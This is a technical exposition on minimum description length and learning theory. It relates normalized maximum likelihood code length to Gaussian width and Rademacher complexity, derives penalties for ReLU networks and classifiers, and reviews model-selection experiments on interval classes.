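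The last result conflicts with a common argument for deep networks. The function 2φ(x) − 4φ(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. A network with 20 hidden units and about 60 weights can apply it ten times, which produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit per piece, so the deep network has far fewer weights. But each piece has a slope of ±1,024, so V is at least 1,024 at any depth, and neither network would be selected under a path penalty without a very large amount of data.

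In practice, most users penalise the sum of squared weights, S, which is known as weight decay. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the path variation V of a network with L weight layers is at most $(S/L)^{L/2}$, provided that we measure the weights into each first-layer unit by their root sum of squares and these weights and thresholds do not exceed 1. A small S therefore guarantees a small V, but the two grow at very different rates. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network without thresholds multiplies S by 4 and both V and the network's output by 1,024.

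## How Gaussian complexity compares with the shortest universal code

Barron and Klusowski's route from Gaussian complexity to a code, through risk and metric entropy, produces a long message and needs a search over a list of networks. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code needs neither a cover nor a list. It is a universal code, meaning that its length is close to that of the best function in a class whatever the labels are. Mourtada proves that with Gaussian noise its worst-case excess length over that function is at most the Gaussian width of the class divided by σ, so any upper bound on the width also gives a bound on the excess length.

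### Shtarkov's formula

Suppose a code gives the labels y the probability density q(y). Its excess over the best function in hindsight is the logarithm of $\max_f p_f(y\mid x)/q(y)$. Shtarkov found the smallest worst-case value of this excess:

$$\mathrm{NML}(\mathcal F)=\log\int\max_{f\in\mathcal F}p_f(y\mid x)\,dy.$$

If the excess of $q$ is at most $C$ for every $y$, then $\max_f p_f(y\mid x)\le e^C q(y)$. Integrating both sides over $y$ gives $\int \max_f p_f(y\mid x)\,dy\le e^C$, so no code has a smaller worst-case excess than the formula gives. The density proportional to $\max_f p_f(y\mid x)$ attains this minimum because its excess equals the formula's value for every $y$.

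For regression with Gaussian noise, the formula becomes geometric. Take σ = 1 for now. On the training inputs, the class is a set A of vectors of n predictions. The best-fitting function corresponds to the point of A nearest to y, so

$$\mathrm{NML}(A)=\log\Big[(2\pi)^{-n/2}\int e^{-\mathrm{dist}(y,A)^2/2}\,dy\Big].$$

For any other σ, we divide the labels and predictions by σ, which replaces A with A/σ.

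The formula no longer contains the network's weights. Two settings of the weights that give the same predictions on the training inputs correspond to the same point of A. Methods that use the estimator's derivatives lack this advantage. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026) calculates NML complexity for the lasso, but excludes ReLU networks with more weights than they need, because the redundant weights make the matrix of derivatives lose rank.

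### Between log(1+w) and w

The simplest class is a single function, for which the integral is 1 and the complexity is zero. For a model with one weight of limited range, A is a segment of some length ℓ. The labels alongside the segment contribute ℓ/√(2π) to the integral and the labels beyond its two ends contribute 1 in total, so the complexity is log(1 + ℓ/√(2π)).

The segment's Gaussian width w is its expected largest inner product with a vector g of standard normal noise. This equals its length ℓ times the expected value of max(z, 0) for a standard normal number z, so w = ℓ/√(2π). The segment's code length is therefore exactly log(1+w). A segment of length 25 has a width of about 10 and a code length of about 2.4 nats.

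If the same total width is divided among k perpendicular segments, A is a box with k sides of width 10/k each. The integral splits into a product, so the complexities of the sides add, as do their widths. The width of the box is still 10, but its complexity is k log(1+10/k), which equals 6.9 nats for k = 10, 9.5 for k = 100 and 9.995 for k = 10,000.

Mourtada proves that every convex set lies between these extremes:

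$$\log(1+w)\;\le\;\mathrm{NML}(A)\;\le\;w.$$

The proof uses intrinsic volumes, which generalise length and area. For a rectangle with sides of widths a and b, the integral is (1+a)(1+b) = 1 + (a+b) + ab, where the last two terms correspond to half the perimeter and the area. For every convex set the integral is a sum of this kind. Its first term is 1, its second is w, and the rest are not negative, so the integral is at least 1 + w, which is the lower bound. By McMullen's inequality from convex geometry, the j-th term after the 1 is at most $w^j/j!$, so the sum is at most $e^w$, which is the upper bound.

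A small ball in many dimensions nearly reaches the upper bound. For a ball of radius r around zero, the largest inner product with the noise is r times the length of g, and that length is close to √n, so w ≈ r√n. To bound the complexity from below, we can rewrite the integral as an average over noise:

$$\mathrm{NML}(A)=\log\mathbb E\exp\Big(\sup_{\theta\in A}\big[\langle\theta,g\rangle-\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\big]\Big).$$

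Every θ in the ball has norm at most r, so Jensen's inequality gives NML(A) ≥ w − r²/2. When n = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the width w is about 10 and the complexity NML(A) is more than 9.99 nats.

The NML complexity is this large even though every function in the ball differs from zero by a root mean square of at most 0.001, a thousandth of the noise level. The ball extends in all 10,000 directions, so some function in it lines up with whatever noise occurs. Choosing that function after seeing the labels shortens their code by about 10 nats, even if they are pure noise, and the NML complexity cancels this gain.

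If the labels come from a function in the ball, a code that treats them as noise around zero is on average at most r²/2 = 0.005 nats longer than necessary. Mourtada calls the best such average guarantee the minimax redundancy and shows that, up to constant factors, it is the smallest value of log N(A, r) + r² over all radii r. But a penalty has to cover the worst case, because training picks the function after seeing the labels.

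The upper bound w also holds for sets that are not convex, because adding points to make a set convex can't reduce its complexity and doesn't change its Gaussian width. The lower bound can fail for such sets. Two points at distance t have Gaussian width t/√(2π), which grows without limit, but their complexity is at most log 2, because Alice can name one of them with a single bit. Networks with path variation at most V and unlimited width form a convex class, since we can average two of them by placing them side by side. Networks of a fixed width generally do not form a convex class, so only the upper bound is certain for them.

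### Naming a ball first

The width is nearly the right price for a small set that extends in many directions, but far too high for a long set in few directions. A better code for a long set first says roughly where in the set the function lies. Cover A with N(A, r) balls of radius r. Alice names a ball and then uses the NML code for the part of A inside it, which costs at most the width of that part. Mourtada defines the local Gaussian width $w_A(r)$ as the largest width of any part of A within distance r of one of its points. Choosing the best radius gives

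$$\mathrm{NML}(A)\le\min_r\big\{w_A(r)+\log N(A,r)\big\}.$$

Here r is the ordinary distance between prediction vectors, so it is √n times the root mean square distance used earlier, divided by σ.

Ten balls of radius 1.25 cover the segment of width 10, and the part of the segment inside each ball has a width of 1. The total is log 10 + 1 ≈ 3.3 nats, compared with a true complexity of 2.4 nats and a width of 10 for the whole segment.

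Mourtada also proves that NML(A) is at least 1/600 of this minimum for every set A, convex or not. No code can avoid either term in the minimum. NML(A) is at least the width of the part of A inside a ball of radius r, minus r²/2. And if A contains N points so far apart that the noise around them hardly overlaps, the integral is at least about N, so NML(A) is at least about log N. Because of the factor of 600, the theorem determines how the complexity grows but not its value in a particular case.

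The lasso shows when the difference matters. Suppose there are d uncorrelated features with a root mean square of 1, the total weight is at most 1, n = 10,000 and σ = 1. For ten features, the penalty √(2n log(2d)) is 245 nats. The true complexity is only about 29 nats. We can calculate it from Rissanen's formula for a fixed number of parameters and a large sample,

$$\mathrm{NML}\approx\frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi}+\log\mathrm{Vol},$$

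where Vol is the volume of the set of allowed weights, here 2¹⁰/10!. The formula gives 28.7 nats, and the smaller intrinsic volumes add about 0.4.

With 1,000 features, the same formula gives −1,533 nats, which is impossible because complexity is never negative. The formula requires the number of examples to be much larger than the square of the ratio of the set's surface area to its volume. Here it must be much larger than d³, which is 1,000 for ten features and a billion for 1,000. Mourtada's result for the lasso covers the 1,000-feature case. If α = V√n/σ lies between 1 and d, the complexity is of order α√(log(ed/α)), while the width is of order α√(log d). For d = 1,000 and α = 100, these differ by a factor of only 1.4. The better guide therefore changes from the number of parameters with ten features to the sum of the weights with 1,000.

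For large classes of functions, the metric entropy determines how fast the complexity grows. Suppose log N grows like $\varepsilon^{-\eta}$ as the radius shrinks, with η < 2. Chaining then gives a local width of order $\varepsilon^{1-\eta/2}$. With n examples, all distances between prediction vectors grow in proportion to s = √n/σ, so the cost inside a ball becomes $s\,\varepsilon^{1-\eta/2}$. This equals the cost of naming the ball when $\varepsilon=s^{-2/(2+\eta)}$, and the complexity is then of order

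$$s^{\,2\eta/(2+\eta)}.$$

Dospolova, Germanskov and Zaporozhets (2026) prove in *Regularity of Gaussian processes, metric entropy and the Wills functional* that this relation between the two exponents is exact for every compact set of finite width, including non-convex sets. The width grows in proportion to s.

The relation applies to ReLU networks with bounded path variation if we measure distance over the input distribution. Nakhleh and Nowak's lower bound on the entropy has η = 2d/(d+3), and the upper bound has η = 2. The complexity then grows at least as fast as $n^{d/(2d+3)}$, while the Gaussian width grows like $n^{1/2}$. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two rates differ by a factor of 1.8 for ten inputs and 1.07 for a hundred. With many inputs, a more refined code could therefore hardly improve on the rate of a penalty proportional to V.

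All these results rely on Gaussian noise, for which the code length depends on Euclidean distance. For other labels, such as classes, the code length grows without limit as the predicted probability of the observed label approaches zero. *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) explains that earlier bounds on Shtarkov's formula were generally too large because they kept probabilities away from zero. The paper instead uses an offset Rademacher complexity, in which a quadratic term reduces the gain from matching random signs, much as $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ does above.

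### A code length for deep networks

The following calculation combines two theorems and does not appear in either paper. Barron and Klusowski bound the Gaussian width of all ReLU networks with L weight layers and path variation at most V by V√(2nK), where K = L log 2 + log(2d). Mourtada's upper bound then gives

$$\mathrm{NML}\le\frac{V\sqrt{2nK}}{\sigma}.$$

This means that for any labels and any network f in the class, Alice can send the labels in at most $-\log p_f(y\mid x)+V\sqrt{2nK}/\sigma$ nats. As a penalty on the empirical risk, the second term is

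$$\mathrm{pen}_n=\lambda V,\qquad\lambda=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}}.$$

The metric entropy bound was 16V√(nK)/σ nats, counting both the code length and the loss of fit, which is about 11 times the V√(2nK)/σ here. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the bound falls from about 5,000 nats per unit of V to 440. The new bound also holds for every network in the class, so the user doesn't need to search a list, the weights can vary continuously, and training can stop at any point.

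Bob also has to know which value of V Alice used. The simplest method is to round V up to one of the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Naming the value 2ʲ takes 2 log(1+j) + 0.5 nats, using the earlier code for whole numbers. This gives a single code that is valid for all values of V, but the rounding can nearly double the penalty.

For example, take n = 10,000, d = 100, L = 3, V = 10 and σ = 1. The penalty is about 3,840 nats if Bob knows V. The doubling grid rounds V up to 16, which raises the total to about 6,150 nats, including 3.7 to encode the rounded value. A finer grid, where each allowed value is 1% larger than the one before, reduces the total to at most about 3,890 nats, including 11 to encode the value.

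None of these figures depends on the width of the network, whereas the traditional penalty of ½ log n per weight, about 4.6 nats here, makes the total depend on it heavily. The table shows both penalties for networks with two hidden layers of equal width, not counting thresholds.

| Units per hidden layer | Weights | Price at ½ log n per weight | Price at V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,100 | 92,600 nats | 3,840 nats |
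| 1,000 | 1,101,000 | 5.1 million nats | 3,840 nats |

The penalty based on the number of weights is smaller than the one based on V only if V is above about 240 for the smaller network or 13,200 for the larger one. But when the outputs are limited to [−1, 1], neither penalty matters at such values of V, because the prediction vectors of any class lie in a 10,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. The complexity of this cube is 10,000 · log(1 + 2/√(2π)), or about 5,870 nats. The weight-based penalties for both networks are far above this limit, and the penalty based on V exceeds it once V is greater than about 15. The penalty of ½ log n per weight applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing sample, which is a poor description of a million weights and 10,000 examples.

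A penalty of 3,840 nats is still large. It equals 0.38 nats per label, so the network with V = 10 gives a shorter message than predicting zero only if it reduces the average squared error on the training labels by at least 0.77σ².

Alice and Bob could not use this code in practice, because calculating the NML density requires the best-fitting network for every possible set of labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this as intractable for deep networks and recommends a prequential code instead, which encodes each label with a model fitted to the previous ones. The proof of the entropy bound uses the same kind of code. But choosing a network with the penalty λV doesn't require running the NML code. It requires only V, K, n and σ, and the code's existence is enough to make the penalty a valid description length.

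### What the code length leaves open about risk

A penalty equal to the width divided by σ becomes $2\sigma G_n$ on the scale of the empirical risk. The previous section gave the same quantity as a bound on the expected error at the training inputs, for least squares over a class with known V. The two results still need separate proofs, because the code length holds for any labels, while the error bound assumes that the true function belongs to the class and that the noise is Gaussian.

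Code length can also grow while the error stays bounded. Suppose the true predictions lie on a segment, and we estimate them by the point of the segment nearest to the labels. With σ = 1, the expected total squared error is at most 1, however long the segment is. The code length is 2.4 nats for a segment of length 25 and 9.2 nats for one of length 25,000. Mourtada attributes the difference to the order in which the information arrives. Coding is equivalent to predicting the labels one at a time, so the first predictions use little data, and a longer segment makes them harder. The estimator uses all the labels at once. Mourtada concludes that global covering numbers control the error of sequential prediction, while local ones, which count only the functions near the truth, control the error of estimation.

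The code length also concerns only the training inputs. Two networks with the same outputs on all of them are the same point of A, even though their outputs may differ elsewhere. This is why Barron and Klusowski's risk proof adds a Rademacher term for new inputs. In the example with V = 10 and outputs in [−1, 1], their bound is 0.77 at the training inputs and 3.84 at new ones, just below the maximum possible error of 4. The network's code length of 0.38 nats per label is well below 0.59, the maximum for any class with these outputs, but the bound guarantees almost nothing about new data.

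Even for coding, it matters that Bob has all the inputs in advance. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) studies the case in which inputs arrive one at a time and each may depend on the labels before it. The smallest worst-case excess is then the logarithm of a similar sum, maximised over all such ways of choosing the inputs. For a finite class of N functions, this excess is still at most log N, but Mourtada's bound for a fixed set A does not cover inputs chosen this way.

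The Barron–Cover theorem connects code length to risk, but it requires a code length for each function on a list and a multiplier α above 1. The NML code assigns lengths only to sets of labels, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The prequential code also needs an extra step to give a guarantee about new data. When the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, Yang and colleagues use the code's excess length to bound, on average, the description length of the trained parameters. They then apply a PAC-MDL bound, which relates a predictor's description length to its error.

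## Rademacher penalties for classifiers, measured with random labels

The penalties for deep networks in the previous two sections rely on theorems that bound a class's complexity by the size of its weights. When the labels take only two values, a user can instead measure the complexity by training the network on random labels. Koltchinskii proposed a penalty based on this measurement in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, and Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi independently proposed nearly the same one in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*.

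### Training on random labels

Suppose that the labels and the network's outputs are +1 or −1. We toss a coin for each of the n training inputs to get a set of random labels, and train the network on them. Let E be the smallest number of errors that any function in the class makes on these labels. A function with k errors agrees with n − k of the random signs and disagrees with k, so its sum of products with the signs is n − 2k. The largest possible sum is therefore n − 2E. Averaging over many sets of random labels gives the Rademacher complexity on these inputs:

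$$\mathrm{Rad}=1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{mean}(E)}{n}.$$

*Falsification and future performance* (Balduzzi, 2011) proves this identity. If the best classifier in a class for each random labelling of 10,000 examples makes 4,700 errors on average, the complexity of the class is 0.06.

Bartlett and Mendelson's risk bound also holds when this measured value replaces the average over possible inputs. In the form Balduzzi quotes, its last term becomes $\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. For 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a measured complexity of 0.06, there is at least a 95% probability that the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most 8.7 percentage points.

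When the measured complexity is used as a penalty to choose a network's size, the bound must hold for all sizes at once, so Koltchinskii adds an allowance to each penalty. With ten sizes, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, his theorem gives an allowance of about 0.085 for each size. He needs only one set of random labels per size. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that one set is usually accurate enough. With 10,000 examples, its estimate has about a 98% chance of being within 0.03 of the true complexity.

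Koltchinskii measures complexity on the sample because older penalties have to cover the worst possible distribution of inputs. These penalties use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Suppose a network can memorise any labels for distinct inputs, but the 10,000 training inputs take only 20 different values, with 500 copies of each. The repetition doesn't change the network's VC dimension. On random labels, however, the network can only choose the majority label for each value, so its measured complexity is about 0.036.

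Bartlett and colleagues also propose a version without coin tosses, called the maximal discrepancy. It is the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between a function's error rates on the first and second halves of the sample. To compute it, we reverse every label in the first half and train once on the modified sample. If the smallest error rate on that sample is e, the maximal discrepancy is 1 − 2e. The formula is the same as for random labels, but the label changes are fixed instead of random.

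For both versions, they bound the expected excess risk by the smallest sum of approximation error and expected complexity over all sizes, plus a remainder. In the conference version of the paper, with 10,000 examples, the remainder for the tenth size on the list is 0.07 for random labels and 0.12 for the maximal discrepancy. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011), in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, compare the two penalties on linear classifiers. They describe the bounds as reliable but not tight, and suggest a way to tighten them.

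All these results require the smallest possible number of errors on the random labels. If training stops at a local minimum, E is too large and the measured complexity too small, so the bound may fail. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem still applies if the algorithm exactly minimises the error over some smaller part of the class, because the penalty is then computed for that part. Anyone training networks by gradient descent would have to justify this assumption. Koltchinskii instead develops a method that builds a finite pool of functions during training and computes the penalty over that pool.

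### The code length

The measured complexity does not depend on the true labels, so a code can use it as a penalty. To obtain a code, we also have to turn error counts into probabilities. Suppose that each label agrees with the classifier with probability 1/(1+e^−β), independently of the others. For β = 1 this probability is 73%, and for β = 4.6 it is 99%. A labelling on which f makes k errors then has probability $e^{-\beta k}/(1+e^{-\beta})^n$. Shtarkov's formula gives the NML complexity

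$$\mathrm{NML}=\log\sum_u e^{-\beta E(u)}-n\log(1+e^{-\beta}),$$

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ labellings u, and E(u) is the smallest number of errors on u.

Both complexities thus depend on how well the class fits every possible labelling. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, credit this observation to Grünwald's 2007 book on MDL, where it is part of an open problem. They prove a precise link between the two complexities for bounded losses in general, but a short calculation is enough to show the link for classifiers.

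The sum over labellings is 2ⁿ times the average of $e^{-\beta E}$ over random labels. Since 2/(1+e^−β) equals $e^{\beta/2}/\cosh(\beta/2)$, we can write

$$\mathrm{NML}=\frac{n\beta}{2}-n\log\cosh\frac\beta2+\log\,\mathrm{mean}\big(e^{-\beta E}\big).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the last term is at least −β·mean(E), which equals −nβ(1−Rad)/2. It can't be much larger, because changing one label changes E by at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality for functions of this type shows that it is at most −β·mean(E) + nβ²/8. Together these give

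$$\frac{n\beta\,\mathrm{Rad}}{2}-n\log\cosh\frac\beta2\;\le\;\mathrm{NML}\;\le\;\frac{n\beta\,\mathrm{Rad}}{2}-n\log\cosh\frac\beta2+\frac{n\beta^2}{8}.$$

We can see how close the bounds are using four points on a line and the classifiers that output −1 to the left of a threshold and +1 to the right of it. These classifiers produce 5 of the 16 labellings exactly. The best threshold makes one error on 9 others and two errors on the remaining 2. The average minimum number of errors is therefore 13/16, so Rad = 1 − 2·(13/16)/4 = 0.594. For β = 1, the sum of e^(−minimum errors) over the labellings is 5 + 9e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² = 8.58. The NML complexity is log 8.58 − 4 log(1+e⁻¹) = 0.897 nats, compared with a lower bound of 0.707 and an upper bound of 1.207.

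We can simplify the upper bound by revealing the random labels one at a time. Each new label moves the expected value of E up or down by the same amount, at most ½, with equal probability. It therefore multiplies the average of the exponential by at most cosh(β/2), which is smaller than the factor $e^{\beta^2/8}$ in Hoeffding's inequality. The two cosh terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{NML}\le\frac{n\beta\,\mathrm{Rad}}{2}.$$

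In the example this bound is 1.19 nats. It has the same form as Mourtada's bound for Gaussian noise, in which the complexity is at most the Gaussian width divided by σ. Here n·Rad, the expected largest sum, replaces the width, and β/2 replaces 1/σ.

For any classifier f in the class, Alice can therefore send the labels in at most

$$n\Big[\beta\Big(\hat R(f)+\frac{\mathrm{Rad}}{2}\Big)+\log(1+e^{-\beta})\Big]$$

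nats. Apart from the few nats needed to name the network's size, minimising this length for a fixed β means minimising the training error rate plus half the Rademacher complexity, and the value of β makes no difference. By the identity for random labels,

$$\hat R(f)+\frac{\mathrm{Rad}}2=\frac12+\hat R(f)-\frac{\mathrm{mean}(E)}{n}.$$

The criterion selects the network size with the largest gap between the error rate on random labels and the error rate on real labels.

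The message length also shows whether a classifier has found any regularity in the labels. Sending the labels without a classifier takes log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats each. With a suitable β, the message above can be shorter than this only if the network makes fewer errors on the real labels than on random ones on average. With the best β, each label takes −a log a − (1−a) log(1−a) nats, where a is the training error rate plus Rad/2. Alice can tell Bob which β to use by first sending the number of errors, which takes log(n+1) nats. If a class with complexity 0.06 has a training error rate of 10% on 10,000 examples, a is 0.13 and the message takes about 3,870 nats, compared with 6,931 without a classifier.

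The risk bound uses Rad as the penalty, which is twice the penalty required for the code. A penalty of Rad still corresponds to a decodable message, but a longer one than necessary. The Barron–Cover theorem with α = 2 also doubles a code length to get a risk bound, though its proof is quite different.

For labels with little noise, nβRad/2 overstates the complexity. As β grows, $e^{-\beta E}$ tends to zero for every labelling except those the class fits perfectly, so the NML complexity approaches the logarithm of the number of such labellings. In the threshold example this limit is log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. At β = 4.6 the complexity is 1.59 nats, while nβRad/2 is 5.5 nats, about twice the code length for four labels sent without a classifier.

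Balduzzi's account of code length also uses the number of labellings that a class fits perfectly. He assumes finitely many possible inputs and considers all labellings of them that agree on the sample with some function in the class. Specifying one of these labellings takes log₂ N bits, where N is the number of sample labellings that the class can produce, plus one bit for each input outside the sample. In the threshold example with ten possible inputs, describing all ten labels, including the six unobserved ones, takes log₂ 5 + 6 ≈ 8.3 bits.

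Balduzzi gives every labelling the same code length, one bit per possible input, and writes Rademacher complexity in terms of the smallest error rate the class can achieve on each labelling, averaged over all labellings. In his account the complexity is therefore an average computed with the help of a code, whereas in the NML bound above, half the complexity multiplied by nβ is the excess length of an actual message. Balduzzi uses the average to connect learning theory with Karl Popper's view that a good theory rules out many possible observations. If a class has low Rademacher complexity, then for most labellings every classifier in it mislabels a large share of the data.

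### Choosing the number of intervals

Experiments on these penalties need a class for which the smallest number of errors can be found exactly. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues devised a suitable problem in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (1997), and later researchers adopted it. The inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the class of complexity d contains all functions that switch between the two labels at most d times. The true function divides this range into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and noise flips each label with probability η. Kearns and colleagues' algorithm finds the function with the fewest errors for every d in nearly linear time.

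They compared three ways of choosing d. The first was a two-part code that sends the positions of the switches and then the positions of the errors. Its length in bits per label is about

$$H(\hat R)+H(d/n),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The second was a version of Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, which adds a penalty based on the VC dimension. Kearns and colleagues removed a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's penalty because that factor made the method uncompetitive. The third was hold-out validation with 10% of the examples.

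With η = 0.2, the two-part code had the lowest error up to just under 1,000 examples, and Vapnik's method had the lowest from there to about 2,500. Beyond that, both performed similarly to hold-out validation, which was never the best but stayed fairly close to the better of the other two.

The two-part code did badly in the middle range because it selected a function that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. Such a function needs about

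$$2\eta(1-\eta)\,n+(1-2\eta)^2s$$

switches, where s is the number of true intervals. For 2,000 examples this is about 676 switches. They cost 0.92 bits per label, while the true function costs 0.29 bits for its switches and 0.72 for its errors, 1.01 in total. At 4,000 examples the totals are 0.91 and 0.89, so the code selects approximately the true function. With η = 0.4, the two-part code still selected far too many switches at 15,000 examples. The same formulas put the change at about 36,000.

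In Zhang's example, a multiplier of α = 2 prevented a similar failure. Kearns and colleagues also tried multiplying the code length of the switches by a constant above 1, but the method then selected too few switches. With a multiplier of 2 and 2,000 examples, the weighted code length is 1.29 bits per label for the true function and only 1 for a constant prediction. The multiplier that guarantees a risk bound thus makes the method need more examples to detect a real pattern.

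Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, tested the random-label penalty on the same problem with η = 0.2, using samples of 50 to 2,000 examples in steps of 50 and averaging the results over 10 trials. His penalty is the largest correlation between the random signs and the errors of a function in the class, which is about Rad/2. Selection with this penalty gave a lower error than Vapnik's method between 50 and 1,300 examples and nearly the same error above that. It performed much like hold-out validation below 900 examples and better above. With 1,000 examples, the penalised error was lowest at about 100 switches for Lozano's penalty and at fewer switches for Vapnik's method. Lozano did not include the two-part code in the comparison.

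To see why the factor of ½ matters, we can calculate the penalties for 2,000 examples. Random labels switch about 1,000 times. Changing an isolated label removes two switches, so a function with 676 switches has to make about 162 errors, or 8%. For a function with only 100 switches, a random-walk calculation gives about 30%. The complexities are therefore 0.84 and 0.40. The table compares four criteria, using the true function's error rate of 20%.

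| Function | Training error | Two-part code, bits per label | With the switches' code length doubled | Training error + Rad/2 | Training error + Rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| True function, about 100 switches | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reproduces every label, 676 switches | 0 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Only the criterion with Rad/2 is lowest at the true function, and it beats the function that reproduces every label by just 0.02. The margin is slightly larger for the best-fitting function with 100 switches, which makes somewhat fewer errors than the true one. The criterion with the full Rad, which the risk bound justifies, selects a constant prediction.

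In this experiment, Rad is essentially a fixed function of d/n, like the penalties it is compared with, and it does better because this function has a better shape. Lozano attributes the advantage of his penalty to its dependence on the distribution of the inputs, but that cannot be the explanation here. A function's switches depend only on the order of the inputs along the line, so the expected complexity is the same for every continuous distribution.

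Kearns and colleagues describe two kinds of problem and prove that every method using only the training error and d/n has a large error on at least one of them, while hold-out validation has a small error on both. Measured penalties can avoid this limitation in other problems, where they also depend on the inputs and the class.

Fromont (2007), in *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification*, reports that Bartlett and colleagues also studied the random-label penalty on the interval problem, comparing it with other penalties computed from the data. Fromont's own experiments replace the random signs with other random weights. One version uses weights from Efron's bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, and another uses gamma-distributed weights. In the first set of experiments, the inputs take 256 values and the candidates divide them into 2, 4, 8, ..., 256 equal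 blocks. The noise is much heavier than in Lozano's experiment, with 45% of labels wrong when the true function has 4 blocks and 40% when it has 64.

With 4 blocks, the gamma weights gave lower errors than the random signs. With 64 blocks, the random signs did best below 1,500 examples and the gamma weights did best above that. Fromont attributes the 4-block result to the size of the penalties. The random-sign penalty was smaller than the largest gap between risk and training error in the class, which it estimates, and the gamma penalty was larger than that gap. The pattern was similar when the true function had 4 or 16 blocks of unequal length.

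Fromont also considers the factor of 2 in the risk bound too pessimistic and found in simulations that the right factor was close to 1. In the notation used here, this is a penalty of Rad/2, which Lozano also used. The penalty that worked in both sets of experiments is therefore the one justified by the code length. All of these experiments used classes of intervals or blocks on a line, for which exact minimisation is possible, so they provide no direct evidence about neural networks.

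### Networks that fit random labels

For large networks, the complexity measured with random labels can be too high to give a useful risk bound. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image-classification networks can fit random labels with no training errors, or almost none. The same networks predict well on new images when they train on the true labels. In a two-class problem, such a network has E close to 0 and a complexity close to 1, so the bound only limits the error rate to at most about 1, which is true of any classifier. If the network makes errors on 1% of the random labels, its complexity is still 0.98.

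The code fails in the same cases. When a class fits every labelling perfectly, mean(E) is zero and no network can make fewer errors on the real labels, so the message is never shorter than the list of labels. The criterion also cannot choose between two networks that both memorise, because it gives them the same total. With the full Rad as the penalty, that total is 1, compared with about 0.5 for a constant prediction on balanced classes. Balduzzi remarked in 2011 that a class able to explain everything has no guarantee, however well it fits the data.

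These results concern the class of all functions that a network can compute, and one way to avoid them is to measure a smaller class. Nakhleh and Nowak's 2026 argument that bounds on the weights can control a class whatever its width supports this approach. Consider ReLU networks with three weight layers, 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, and 10,000 examples. By Barron and Klusowski's bound, the Rademacher complexity of those with path variation at most V is at most 0.044V. A network whose outputs exactly equal a set of random labels must therefore have a path variation of at least 23 on average. If a network with V = 5 has outputs close to the true labels, it fits them more closely than any such network can fit typical random labels.

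This comparison has to use the network's outputs, not only their signs, because limiting V does not reduce the number of labellings the signs can produce. Dividing all the output weights by 100 divides V by 100 but leaves every predicted class unchanged. A guarantee for the predicted classes therefore requires a loss that also counts correct predictions with small outputs as full or partial errors.

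The prequential bound of Yang and colleagues, also from 2026, depends on the labels the network actually learned rather than on a measure of a class's complexity, so the network's ability to memorise other labels does not make the bound vacuous.

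## Losses other than log loss, and models that are wrong

A code length is minus the logarithm of a probability, so choosing a network by code length means scoring it by log loss. Users often care about another loss, such as the share of wrong classes or the absolute error of a forecast. The earlier codes handled these losses by assuming Gaussian noise with known σ for regression, and the same chance of a wrong label at every input for classification. Grünwald and Mehta build probabilities from any bounded loss without such an assumption and use them to bound the excess risk. But these probabilities depend on the unknown source of the data, so Bob cannot use them to decode a message. A code that he can decode still needs an assumption about the noise, and if that assumption is false, the shortest message may come from a bad predictor even with unlimited data.

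### Turning a loss into probabilities

Write z for an example (x, y), p for the true density of examples, and f* for the function in the class with the smallest risk. Let $r_f(z)$ be the loss of f on z minus the loss of f*, so that the expected value of $r_f$ is the excess risk of f. Grünwald and Mehta assign to f the density

$$q_f(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{-\eta\,r_f(z)}}{C_f},\qquad C_f=\mathbb E\,e^{-\eta\,r_f(Z)}.$$

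Compared with p, this density gives more probability to examples on which f has lower loss than f* and less to those on which it has higher loss. Dividing by $C_f$ makes the total 1. The learning rate η > 0 sets how many nats correspond to one unit of loss. It is unrelated to the label noise η in the interval experiments.

For squared loss and Gaussian noise around f*, setting η = 1/(2σ²) gives $C_f=1$ and a Gaussian density for the label, centred on f(x). This is the code used in the earlier sections. If η is halved, the density is centred halfway between f*(x) and f(x).

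### One complexity in three settings

Let $\hat f$ be the function that training returns on a sample $z^n=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, and let w be any non-negative function of the sample, fixed in advance. Define

$$S=\int q_{\hat f}(z^n)\,w(z^n)\,dz^n,\qquad \mathrm{COMP}=\frac1\eta\big(\log S-\log w(z^n)\big).$$

Under the integral, $\hat f$ changes with the sample, so S need not be 1 even when w is 1 everywhere. Grünwald and Mehta's theorem is

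$$\mathbb E\,r^{\mathrm{ann}}(\hat f)\le\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n r_{\hat f}(z_i)+\mathrm{COMP}\Big],\qquad r^{\mathrm{ann}}(f)=-\frac1\eta\log C_f.$$

Here $r^{\mathrm{ann}}$ is the annealed excess risk, which never exceeds the excess risk and approaches it as η goes to zero. For empirical risk minimisation, the sum on the right is at most zero because f* is one of the candidates.

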